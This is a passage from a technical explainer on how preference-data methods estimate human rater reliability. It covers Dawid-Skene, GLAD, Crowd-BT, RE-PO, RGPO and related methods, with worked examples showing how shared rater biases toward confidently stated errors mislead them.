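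EM needs starting values, and Raykar and colleagues use the share of raters who chose each label. Each round then makes the votes at least as probable as before, but EM can stop at a solution that is better only than nearby ones. Trying several starting points may help. Reversing every label and changing every accuracy a to 1 − a gives another solution that fits the votes equally well, so the developer has to assume, without evidence from the votes, that raters are right more often than wrong.

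Raykar and colleagues tested the method on 800 questions about whether one sentence followed from another. Each question had ten answers from a pool of 164 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. EM recovered the correct answers more often than majority voting did and needed fewer workers to reach a given accuracy.

### Item difficulty, text features and pairwise comparisons

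Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues later relaxed the model in *Whose Vote Should Count More* by letting items differ in difficulty. In their version, GLAD, a labeller with ability α labels an item correctly with probability σ(αβ), where β is positive and smaller for harder items. In a simulation with 50 labellers and 1,000 images, every labeller was right about the easy half. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid-Skene model and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but majority voting in such a group would almost never be wrong. The reported errors fit a ratio of 1 to 25.

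GLAD also did better on real photographs of smiles, which Mechanical Turk workers sorted into enjoyment smiles and social smiles. It matched expert labels on 78% of the 160 images, compared with 72% for majority voting. But in GLAD, greater difficulty can lower an able labeller's accuracy no further than 50%, so the model cannot represent a confident-error pair on which a generally good rater is right 40% of the time. If most raters choose the false answer, GLAD will tend to treat the pair as easy and accept that answer.

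Raykar and colleagues' extension trains a classifier while estimating the raters' reliability. In the expectation step, the classifier's prediction from an item's features replaces the fixed share π, so it acts as one more vote. The estimated labels then help retrain the classifier. In a simulation with one expert radiologist and seven novices, the estimated labels ranked a cancer above a harmless lesion 96.7% of the time, compared with 87.2% for majority voting. With four real radiologists and 75 biopsied lesions, the figures were 94.4% and 93.7%. The gain may have been smaller because the simulated radiologists made mistakes independently by design, while the real ones may have misjudged the same lesions. For AI answers, the classifier could be a reward model that reads the text. If it learned the raters' preference for a confident tone, it would reinforce that preference in the estimated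 labels.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, put reliability into the Bradley-Terry model. In their method, Crowd-BT, rater j has a probability η_j of agreeing with the true preference, so that

P(rater j prefers A to B) = η_j · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η_j) · σ(r(B) − r(A)).

With η_j = 1 this is the usual formula. With η_j = 0.5 the rater's choices have no effect on the scores, and with η_j = 0 they count in reverse. Chen and colleagues recommend starting every η_j at 1 if most raters are good, and otherwise starting each at the rater's accuracy on a few gold pairs.

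One suggested substitute for expert labels is to treat a pair as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. This saves money, but if 70% of raters fall for confident errors, pairs containing those errors will rarely reach 90% agreement. The gold set will then consist almost entirely of pairs without such errors and will not show which raters are fooled.

### Seven raters against three

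A variant of the earlier 1,000-pair example shows how shared bias affects the Dawid-Skene model. Ten raters judge every pair, and all ten choose the correct answer in the 600 plain pairs. In the 400 confident-error pairs, seven raters always choose the false answer and the other three always choose the correct one. Each of the seven therefore has a true accuracy of 0.6, and each of the three has a true accuracy of 1.0.

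A majority vote gets the plain pairs right and the confident-error pairs wrong. The seven match the majority labels on all 1,000 pairs, and the three match them on 600. The first maximization step therefore gives the seven a score of 1.0 and the three a score of 0.6, the reverse of the truth. In the next expectation step, raters with a perfect score outweigh everyone else, so the labels and scores stay the same. Starting from vote shares, which give each false answer an initial probability of 0.7, only delays this result. The scores are 0.88 and 0.72 after one round and, to two decimal places, 1.00 and 0.60 after two.

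Other starting points do not solve the problem, because the wrong explanation fits the votes better than the true one. If raters make mistakes independently, it is very unlikely that three of them will make the same 400 mistakes, as the wrong explanation requires, but even less likely that seven will, as the true one requires. Under the likelihood formula, the votes are about e^2,692 times as probable given the wrong explanation as given the true one. The votes would be exactly the same if the seven really were perfect and the three shared a blind spot, so no method can distinguish the two cases from the votes alone.

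The final labels are right on 60% of pairs, the same as an unlimited majority vote in the original example. But the developer now also has misleading scores for the raters, and dismissing the lowest-scoring raters would remove the only three who notice confident errors.

Including tone in the model could help. Suppose the correct answer sounds surer in all 600 plain pairs, and each label records whether the rater chose the surer or the more hesitant answer. A full confusion matrix can then show that the seven choose the surer answer whichever one is correct, so their votes give no evidence of correctness. Starting from vote shares, EM now finds the correct labels for all 1,000 pairs. It succeeds because it fits a hidden difference between pairs that would explain why the three raters change their choice together, and in this example that difference is correctness. If the three instead shared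 a taste for hesitant answers on certain topics, the votes could look the same, and the model's labels would reflect that taste instead of correctness.

### Why raters make the same mistakes

Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that conditional independence does not hold in general. Almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, for example, so correct judgments cluster on the easy cases. *Max-MIG* (2019) describes junior experts who make similar mistakes because the same senior expert advised them, and notes that methods assuming independent mistakes then give biased results.

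Medical researchers have studied the problem closely because they use the same kind of model to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when no perfect test is available. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) explains that two tests may both give a false positive because of some other condition, and that several tests may all miss mild cases. Similarly, a confident tone can mislead many raters at once, and most of them can miss a subtle error.

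A model that ignores dependence between raters treats each vote as separate evidence, even if several raters are responding to the same cue. For example, if seven raters who are each right 60% of the time all choose A, and A and B were equally likely in advance, the model gives A a probability of 94%. If all seven were following the same cue, their votes would provide no more evidence than one rater's, and the probability would be 60%. Koukounari and colleagues warn that ignoring this dependence also makes estimates of the raters' accuracy too high.

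Statisticians have developed models that allow for dependence, but these are hard to apply to preference data. Koukounari and colleagues report that different forms of dependence lead to substantially different accuracy estimates, and that the forms are usually very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. MultiPref has only four ratings per pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, analysts need to know which tests depend on one another, ideally from an understanding of how the tests work. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated models with explicit links between tests, including cases where the analyst does not know the links in advance.

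The simple model can still be better than relying on a single imperfect authority. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the results but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard. A specialist's first verdict on a hard claim is often wrong, so it may be better to treat it as another fallible rating than as the correct label.

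Assuming that each rater behaves the same way across all items can cause problems even when raters make mistakes independently. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) considers two groups of workers, each expert on a type of item that the other group knows nothing about. As the number of items grows, the error rate of majority voting falls exponentially, but the error rate of the Dawid-Skene model cannot fall exponentially.

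For example, suppose that 80% of pairs are about medicine and 20% are about law. Three raters know medicine and three know law. They are right 90% of the time on their own subject and guess on the other. On average, the medical raters are right 82% of the time and the legal raters 58%. If the model uses these averages, one medical rater has a weight of 1.52, while all three legal raters together have 0.97. The medical raters' guesses then decide the label on legal pairs, and it is right only half the time. A simple majority of the six, with a coin toss for ties, would be right 86% of the time on either subject. The weighted vote is still slightly more accurate across all pairs, at 88%, so the failure on law doesn't show in the overall accuracy. Estimating reliability separately for each subject would avoid this, but requires more ratings from each person.

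### Combining gold labels with inferred ones

Gold labels can supply information that the votes lack. Koukounari and colleagues concluded from simulations that when a disease is rare, researchers need true results for some patients to reduce bias in the accuracy estimates. The benefit of gold labels depends on how the developer uses them.

One method, which Whitehill and colleagues call "clamping", is to fix the labels of the checked items and run EM on the rest. In the seven-against-three example, suppose experts have checked 20 of the 400 confident-error pairs. With those labels fixed, the seven raters are wrong on 20 pairs and apparently right on 980, so their score falls only to 0.98, while the score of the three rises to 0.62. The seven still outvote the three on every unchecked pair, so the estimates stop changing.

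| | Seven raters | Three raters |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy on all 1,000 pairs | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Score from votes alone | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Score with 20 gold labels fixed | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Score on the 20 gold pairs alone | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Scoring the raters on the 20 gold pairs alone separates the groups completely. Clamping the gold labels weakens this evidence because each one counts no more than any of the 980 inferred labels, which mostly repeat the majority's opinion. If the model starts from majority vote, the experts would have to check about 240 of the 400 confident-error pairs, more than half, before the model reversed its estimates of which raters are more reliable.

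Gold labels can also supply the starting values for EM. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels this way to combine the outputs of two AI classifiers. Two classifiers are too few for the votes alone to determine their error rates, so the estimates depend heavily on the starting values.

The choice of gold pairs matters just as much. If experts check 50 pairs in the same proportions as the full dataset, 30 plain and 20 confident-error, the seven raters start at 0.6 and the three at 1.0, their true accuracies. EM stays at this solution and labels every pair correctly, even though the wrong solution fits the votes better. But if the starting scores come only from the 20 confident-error pairs, the seven start near 0 and the three near 1. The model then reverses the seven raters' votes on plain pairs too, so it labels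 all 400 confident-error pairs correctly and all 600 plain pairs incorrectly.

Keeping gold labels and agreement as separate sources of evidence is safer. The developer can use gold labels to measure reliability on each kind of pair, and agreement to detect differences in carelessness among raters with similar biases. If the two methods rank the raters very differently, many of the raters may share a bias. In the example, the seser raters score 1.0 on agreement and 0 on the confident-error gold pairs.

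### Raters with few labels

Many crowd workers judge only a handful of pairs, so their estimated reliability can be extreme. If a rater judges three pairs and agrees with the inferred label each time, the basic method estimates an accuracy of 1.0 and gives the rater unlimited weight. Extra label options make this worse, because a three-by-three confusion matrix has six free values to estimate for each rater. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes this as overfitting, and its remedies include a hybrid model and a single confusion matrix shared by all raters.

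Raykar and colleagues use a prior, which works like a set of imaginary earlier results. If the developer expects a typical accuracy of 80% and gives this expectation the weight of ten pairs, the estimate becomes

(8 + correct answers) / (10 + pairs judged).

For the rater with three correct answers out of three, this gives 11/13, or 85%. For a rater with 270 correct out of 300, it gives 90%, almost the same as the raw figure. The guide to Stan, a programming language for statistics, covers hierarchical versions of the Dawid-Skene model, in which the data from all raters help determine what to expect of each one.

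A prior based on ordinary work can mislead on confident-error pairs. A rater who gets 8 of 20 such pairs right has a raw accuracy of 40%, but the formula above gives 16/30, or 53%. The rater's votes would then count slightly in favour of the chosen answer, when they should count slightly against it. A developer who measures reliability by type of pair therefore needs a separate prior for each type.

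### Users who vote on their own questions

Reliability is harder to estimate for product users than for crowd workers who have given few labels. A user who chooses between two replies is usually the only person who judges that pair, so there are no other raters to compare with. The platform also cannot easily use gold questions or repeats, because users choose their own prompts. However, users often know more about their own questions than a crowd worker would.

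Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should prefer the stronger model more often than someone who clicks at random. Let μ be the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win if everyone paid attention, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. Then

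P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½).

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 votes, and a random clicker will choose it in about 25, give or take 7. EM estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each user's η from their votes. The developer can then discard the votes of the least attentive users.

The votes alone cannot determine both μ and η. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that the developer knows μ, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of pairs labelled by engineers or language experts. With 40 labels and a true μ of 0.74, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. If the developer estimated μ at 0.87, a fully attentive user would appear to have an η of only 0.65.

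Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who cast 50 votes each, using a reward model's preferences to represent those of an attentive person. They trained a model on the votes with DPO and measured how often it beat the starting model. The filter kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness.

| How often the stronger model should win | All votes | Filtered votes | Filtered by true attentiveness |
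|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter helped when one model was stronger, but made no difference when both replies came from the same model, because attentive users and random clickers then behave alike. The method can therefore find careless users who behave as the formula assumes, but these results do not show how well it works on real people, who may be careful with short replies and careless with long ones. Cai and Li suggest letting attentiveness vary from pair to pair in future versions.

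Attentiveness in this sense is also different from noticing errors. Suppose a typical attentive user prefers the stronger model 90% of the time, partly because it writes better, but the stronger model gives the more correct answer in only 70% of pairs. A user who always chose the more correct answer would get an η of (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.5. The method would treat this user as half attentive and might discard the most accurate votes in the dataset.

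### When disagreement is a matter of taste

All these methods assume that every pair has a true label, or at least a shared preference that careful raters would follow. This assumption is often doubtful for overall preferences. Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined came from differences of taste or unclear prompts, and length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one case, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies had 356 and 53 words, either of which is a reasonable length.

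The Dawid-Skene model treats a minority taste in preference ratings as unreliability. If six of ten raters like detailed answers, four like short ones, and the two groups disagree on half the pairs, the model gives the six a score of 1.0 and the four 0.5. Since 0.5 is the score of someone who guesses, the four have no influence, although they may be judging every pair carefully and consistently.

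Huang and colleagues anticipate this objection when they present RGPO. They say the hidden label is a statistical summary of conflicting ratings and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. This avoids claiming that one taste is right, but it also changes what reliability means. A high score then shows that a rater agrees with the summary, which isn't evidence that the rater is right about anything else.

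Zhang and colleagues have the reward model predict disagreement instead of resolving it. Their model gives each answer an average score and a spread, which can be wide for a divisive answer. On MultiPref, it predicted raters' choices as well as a standard Bradley-Terry model did, with 66.4% accuracy compared with 66.3%. It was better at recognising pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, ranking such a pair above one without strong disagreement 61.5% of the time. The standard model did so 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Modelling the spread preserves differences of taste, but a wide spread does not show whether raters like different styles or whether only some of them noticed a false statement.

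The objection is much weaker when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a stated drug dose is right. Developers can therefore ask raters to mark each answer as correct or incorrect, separately from which answer they prefer. They can then apply the Dawid-Skene model only to the correctness marks and preserve disagreements in the preference ratings. The model estimates two error rates for each rater, one for accepting false answers and one for rejecting true ones.

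Asking about correctness does not remove shared bias. Hosking and colleagues asked raters directly about factual errors, and the raters still missed most of them. If five raters each have a one-in-ten chance of noticing a particular false statement, all five will accept it 59% of the time, even if they judge independently. The votes are then the same as for a true answer that everyone accepts, so weighting the raters differently cannot distinguish the two cases.

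## Training with estimated rater reliability

Developers who estimate each rater's reliability, from gold questions or from agreement with other raters, must then decide how the estimates should affect training. Most methods give each rater a single number, which limits the influence of careless raters but does not correct labels on the kinds of pairs that fool careful raters too. Some methods can reverse a label, but they do so when it conflicts with the model's current prediction or with the view of most raters.

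### Putting reliability into the loss

Let d be the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. A reward model produces these scores directly, and DPO derives them from the assistant's probabilities. The ordinary loss for a label is L(d) = −log σ(d), and L(−d) is the loss if the label were reversed.

The simplest change is to multiply the loss by a weight:

loss = w · L(d).

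A label with a weight of 2 counts as two labels, and one with a weight of 0 is ignored. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining several consistency checks into one reliability score per rater and using that score to weight the rater's labels. The developer could average the checks or take the lowest result, in which case a rater who failed any one check would lose most of their influence. With either method, a rater who is consistently wrong would keep full weight.

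A soft label treats the rater's choice as probably right instead of certainly right:

loss = w · L(d) + (1 − w) · L(−d).

Here w is the probability that the label is correct. Under the ordinary loss, a model can always lower its loss on a single label by widening the gap between the two scores. With w = 0.9, however, the loss is smallest at a gap of about 2.2, since σ(2.2) ≈ 0.9, and rises beyond that.

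A third option is to multiply the score difference by a number θ for each rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(θ · (r(A) − r(B))).

This is the formula used earlier to model effort. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use EM to learn each worker's θ together with the scores of the items being compared. In their experiments, the method worked well despite spammers and workers who gave reversed answers.

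The developer can also assume that each label has a probability ε of being the reverse of the true preference:

loss = −log[(1 − ε) · σ(d) + ε · σ(−d)].

Crowd-BT uses this formula with a separate ε for each rater. Unlike the multiplier θ, ε limits a rater's accuracy even on obvious pairs. A rater with θ = 0.5 is right 62% of the time when the true gap is one point and 88% when it is four, but a rater with ε = 0.2 is never right more than 80% of the time. The multiplier therefore suits raters who struggle with close calls, while the flip probability suits those who sometimes click the wrong button. Neither describes a rater who judges most pairs well but usually prefers a wrong answer when it is stated confidently.

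*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary with the content of a pair and the relation between its two answers. It attributes flips mainly to outside causes, such as distraction or tampering, rather than mistakes of judgment. Such a model could in principle give confident-error pairs a flip probability above one half, which would reverse their labels, but preference labels alone do not show which pairs need this.

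### One weight per rater, or one per type of pair

In the earlier 1,000-pair example, a typical rater is right on 80% of plain pairs and 40% of confident-error pairs, or 64% overall. With one accuracy figure per rater, the log-odds weight from the Dawid-Skene model is

log(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.58.

This is positive, so every label keeps its direction, including the 240 wrong ones on confident-error pairs. With a separate figure for each type of pair, the weights are

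plain pairs: log(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39
confident-error pairs: log(0.40 / 0.60) ≈ −0.41.

The minus sign means the label counts in reverse. The developer should not put the negative number directly into the weighted loss, because the model could then lower the loss without limit by widening the gap. Reversing the label and giving it a weight of 0.41 is safer.

The next table shows what a reward model would learn from each loss if it were flexible enough to fit each type of pair separately. Each figure is the correct answer's score minus the false answer's, so a negative figure means the model scores the false answer higher. The soft-label and flip-probability rows assume that 10% of labels are wrong.

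| Loss | Plain pairs | Confident-error pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| Every label weighted 0.58 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| Soft labels | 1.05 | −0.32 |
| Flip probability | 1.95 | −0.51 |
| Labels reversed on confident-error pairs | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Giving every label the same weight changes nothing. Using soft labels narrows the gaps, while using a flip probability widens them. Only reversing the labels by type makes the model prefer the correct answer in the confident-error pairs, and someone has to check the facts to find those pairs.

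Positive weights can help if some raters are better than others at noticing confident errors. Suppose that 10% of the raters are the fact-checkers from the screening example, who are right on 90% of plain pairs and 80% of confident-error pairs. Their overall accuracy of 86% gives them a weight of 1.82, while the other raters have a weight of 0.58. Weighting raises the share of labels favouring the correct answer on confident-error pairs from 44% to 50.4%, so the model would score the true and false answers almost equally. Even this result assumes that the developer has measured every rater's accuracy against gold labels.

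Weighting ratings by more general signs of rater reliability has helped little. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested more than ten such signs, including raters' English proficiency and fatigue, on six preference datasets. On four datasets, the best sign changed the average log-loss, a measure of how well predicted probabilities fit the labels, by 0.0002 or less. On the other two, weighting made the fit worse. All six datasets contain subjective preferences, so weighting might still help on factual questions.

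### Correcting for a known rate of random errors

If labels flip at random and the developer knows how often, a different loss can remove the effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose

loss = [(1 − ε) · L(d) − ε · L(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss subtracts the reversed-label loss, whereas a soft label adds it. For example, if the truly better answer leads by two points, the uncorrected loss is 0.13 with a correct label and 2.13 with a reversed one. With ε = 0.1, the corrected losses are −0.12 and 2.38, respectively. Nine labels in ten are correct, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 2.38 = 0.13, the same as with clean data.

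The correction works only on average. In the same example, the ordinary loss gives a correct label a weight of 0.12 in the next training step and a wrong one 0.88. The corrected loss raises these weights to 0.24 and 1.01, so a wrong label pushes the model further in the wrong direction, and the method relies on correct labels being common enough to compensate. It also needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many when 10% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

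Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the loss on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, completed the reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive reviews. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and reversed 40% of the training labels at random. The table gives the average reward of the trained models' reviews.

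| Labels and loss | DPO | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% reversed, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% reversed, soft labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% reversed, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This is strong evidence that the correction works when its assumption holds, since the researchers created exactly the kind of error it assumes. They also trained Llama 2 7B on real human preferences between chatbot replies. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with those the raters had preferred. Relative to the starting model, the win rate improved by 51% with the corrected loss, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with soft labels. Nobody knew the true error rate in this dataset, so the researchers tried four values of ε and kept the one that best predicted held-out labels. If the raters share a bias, choosing ε this way favors agreement with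 that bias.

The method requires ε to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information. Raters in the 1,000-pair example are wrong on 60% of confident-error pairs, but their overall error rate of 36% would look acceptable. With ε = 0.36, the corrected loss would widen the false answer's lead in those pairs from 0.41 to 1.79, because it treats the raters' 60% preference for the false answer as a stronger preference diluted by random errors.

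### Letting the model judge its labels

A single error rate treats every label as equally doubtful. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead estimate the probability that each label is right, using the rater's reliability η and the model's own opinion of the pair. If the model currently gives the labelled preference a probability P, then

w = Pη / (Pη + (1 − P)(1 − η)).

The result goes into the soft-label loss. The rater's new reliability is the average w of all the labels they have given, and the method keeps updating each estimate from the other as training continues. In practice, it adjusts η slightly after each small batch.

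Early in training, P is near 0.5 and w is close to η, so the method resembles ordinary soft labelling. Later, if the model's prediction contradicts a label strongly enough that P falls below 1 − η, w falls below one half and the loss favours the other answer. The method can therefore reverse a label, which a positive weight cannot do, but the labels it reverses depend on the model's existing predictions.

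The next table gives w for a label favouring each answer in a confident-error pair. It uses η = 0.9 for the rater, the initial value Cao and colleagues give every rater.

| Model's probability for the false answer | w if the rater chose the false answer | w if the rater chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.32 |

In the top row, the model has a 60% preference for the false answer, which is what it would learn from the typical rater's labels. At this level, it already treats the wrong label as more reliable than the correct one. Once its preference for the false answer passes 90%, it starts to reverse correct labels.

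The same bias affects the raters' scores. If the model has learned from typical raters in the 1,000-pair example, a full update gives a typical rater a reliability of 0.91, although their true accuracy is 0.64. A fact-checker with a true accuracy of 0.86 scores 0.92, barely higher. On the confident-error pairs alone, the average w is 0.87 for the fact-checker's labels and 0.90 for the typical rater's.

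Cao and colleagues prove that the updates converge to a rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities match the noise-free preferences exactly. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence, but they did not see this in their experiments, which started from models that already followed instructions well. When they added random errors to a dataset, the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones, with GPT-4o's labels treated as correct. But adding random errors does not test what happens when the model and the raters make the same mistake.

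The main results come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The figures below are win rates adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with soft labels | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

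The corrected loss did no better than ordinary DPO here, although it had succeeded with artificial errors. RE-PO did better, but its gain depends on the settings. With Mistral, starting η at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9 gave win rates of about 31%, which would reduce the gain from 7 points to between 2 and 3. The datasets for these runs did not identify individual raters, so the method treated all labels as if they came from one rater.

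Another test used MultiPref, which has 227 identified raters. RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama, and the gains were similar with a different AI judge. These results support using RE-PO to handle uneven human feedback, although win rates measure which answers the judge picks, not whether those answers are true.

In one example from RE-PO, a prompt asked for the category number of a text about a film, and both answers gave the right number. The dataset preferred the answer that went on to invent and solve a series of unrelated problems, and RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was right at 0.037. The correction seems sensible, since the other answer was much closer to what the prompt asked for. But a model can detect rambling from the text alone, while it would need to know the right drug dose to detect a wrong one.

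### Weighting pairs by agreement

RGPO, the method by Huang and colleagues, estimates rater reliability before training. It fits the Dawid-Skene model to the raters' votes, takes the most probable label for each pair and drops the ties. A rater's reliability score is the average of three probabilities: those of giving the right label when the true label is A, when it is B and when it is a tie.

The method then weights each remaining pair by how far its raters agree. Ignoring tie votes, let p be the share of the vote for answer A, with each rater's vote counted in proportion to their reliability. The agreement score is

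s = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. The weight on the pair's DPO loss is

½ · (tanh(s / λ) + 1).

The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as s grows, and λ controls how fast. At the default of λ = 1, the formula gives a weight of 0.50 to an evenly split pair, 0.51 to a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters, and 0.88 to a unanimous vote. The weight is never negative and depends only on agreement, so a false answer that everyone prefers gets the largest weight.

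In the earlier seven-against-three example, the Dawid-Skene model gives the seven raters who fall for confident errors a reliability score of 1.0 and the other three 0.6. If all ten votes counted equally, the wrong label on a confident-error pair would have a weight of 0.56. Weighting the votes by these scores raises it to 0.63.

Raters can unanimously prefer an answer that contains errors. Huang and colleagues give a pair of answers with a unanimous vote as an example of a reliable training signal. The prompt asked for an explanation of the uniform distribution in two dimensions, and all six raters preferred an answer that used a square with sides of length 1. It placed the point (0.5, 0.75) at the centre of the square, which is at (0.5, 0.5), and put (0.1, 0.9) in the top right corner instead of near the top left. The paper shows only the beginning of each answer, so the rejected one may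 have contained worse errors.

The researchers trained models on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2, using only the helpfulness labels. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the method treated everyone who gave the first rating of a pair as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on up to six. They found systematic differences between these six positions, but a position's reliability score does not measure the reliability of any individual rater.

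The main tests were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which a model's answers are compared with those of an older version of GPT-4. With Llama 3 8B and MultiPref, RGPO raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from DPO's 43.7% to 46.6%. The table shows the results for other versions of the training.

| Training on MultiPref | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% |
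| DPO without the labels that raters were unsure of | 45.2% |
| RGPO without the Dawid-Skene step | 42.5% |
| RGPO without the agreement weights | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 46.6% |

The agreement weights did not help on their own, but they added 1.2 points once the Dawid-Skene step had chosen the labels. On this benchmark, that step alone did about as well as the much simpler method of dropping labels that raters had marked as unsure, although it had a clearer lead on AlpacaEval 2. Other values of λ gave between 44.3% and 46.2%, so the 2.9-point improvement is for the best of several values.

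The gains also varied with the model and the type of training. With Qwen 2.5 7B on MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%, and adding it to IPO, a related method, lowered the rate from 81.3% to 80.9%. One of the largest gains came with SimPO, another relative of DPO. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with SimPO alone cut its win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO added, the win rate still fell, but to 26.1%.

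Part of the improvement probably comes from the pairs that RGPO leaves out. A simple vote produced ties on 12% of pairs in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, while the Dawid-Skene step produced ties on 29% and 32%, respectively. RGPO drops ties, so it trained on about 7,400 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,200. Removing unclear pairs is reasonable when raters differ only in taste, but if they disagree because some of them noticed a factual error, it discards the only labels that recorded the error.

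In these experiments, RGPO often made models more likely to win comparisons of overall quality. The experiments do not show whether it also improved accuracy, because the training labels were for helpfulness and the researchers did not check the models' answers against gold labels.

### Adjusting for how raters use the scale

When raters give scores out of 100, some differences between them have nothing to do with reliability. One person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes rater j's rating of an answer with reward-model score r as

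rating = α_j · r + β_j + random error,

where α_j measures how much the rater spreads out their scores and β_j how generous they are. Someone who has rated only a few answers gives too little data to estimate these numbers well, so the method moves each estimate towards the average for the whole pool:

adjusted estimate = ω · (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (pool average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

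Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the variance of the error in this rater's estimate. Suppose raters' generosity has a variance of 100, and a single rating measures it with an error variance of 500. After five ratings, V is 100 and ω is 0.5, so a rater who seems 20 points more generous than average gets an adjustment of 10 points. After 45 ratings, ω is 0.9 and the adjustment is 18 points. The formula works much like the earlier prior for raters with few labels, but it estimates how a rater uses the scale instead of how accurate they are.

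Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters from PRISM. Compared with using the same α and β for everyone, it reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%). Separate estimates without the pool average had an error of 23.7. The method needed at least five ratings per person to beat the common values and did worse than them with about three. It also made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and Raj recommends checking its effect on minority groups whose members have given few ratings.

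Stretching a rater's scale by α_j and shifting it by β_j does not change which of two answers the adjusted scores favour, as long as α_j is positive. Pair accuracy was therefore 68.34% with and without the personal adjustments. Most of the reduction in error came from β_j, which cancels out when a rater compares two answers. This leaves only α_j, which plays the same part as the multiplier θ. On MultiPref, where raters choose between answers, the method reduced the error by only 0.5%.

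In a separate experiment, Raj used the adjusted scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them with DPO. A Mistral model became 12.9 points more accurate at predicting the choices of people who were not in the training data. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the person's choice, even if that choice was a false answer. The method therefore makes a model agree better with individual raters instead of the typical one, which is useful for matters of taste but does not make its judgments of fact more accurate.

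### Negative trust

A rater who is usually wrong could be as useful as one who is usually right, if the developer knew to reverse their labels. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) allow for this with TriTrust, a method that uses the multiplier formula but lets the multiplier, called trust, be positive, zero or negative. With a trust of −1, a label in favour of A has the same effect on the scores as an ordinary label in favour of B.

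The method learns trust and reward together, so it estimates each rater's trust from whether their labels agree with the current reward model. This creates an ambiguity like the one in the Dawid-Skene model. If every score and every trust value changes sign, the predicted probability of every label stays the same. The labels alone therefore cannot determine whether most raters are right and a few answer in reverse, or the opposite.

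To choose between these solutions, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in all raters and a reward model that scores everything the same. The first training step follows the majority, and later steps reinforce that choice by raising trust in raters who agree with it. The next table gives the share of 200 simulated runs that ended with the correct solution. It also includes a version that started from large random scores.

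| Simulated raters | Equal scores at the start | Random scores at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

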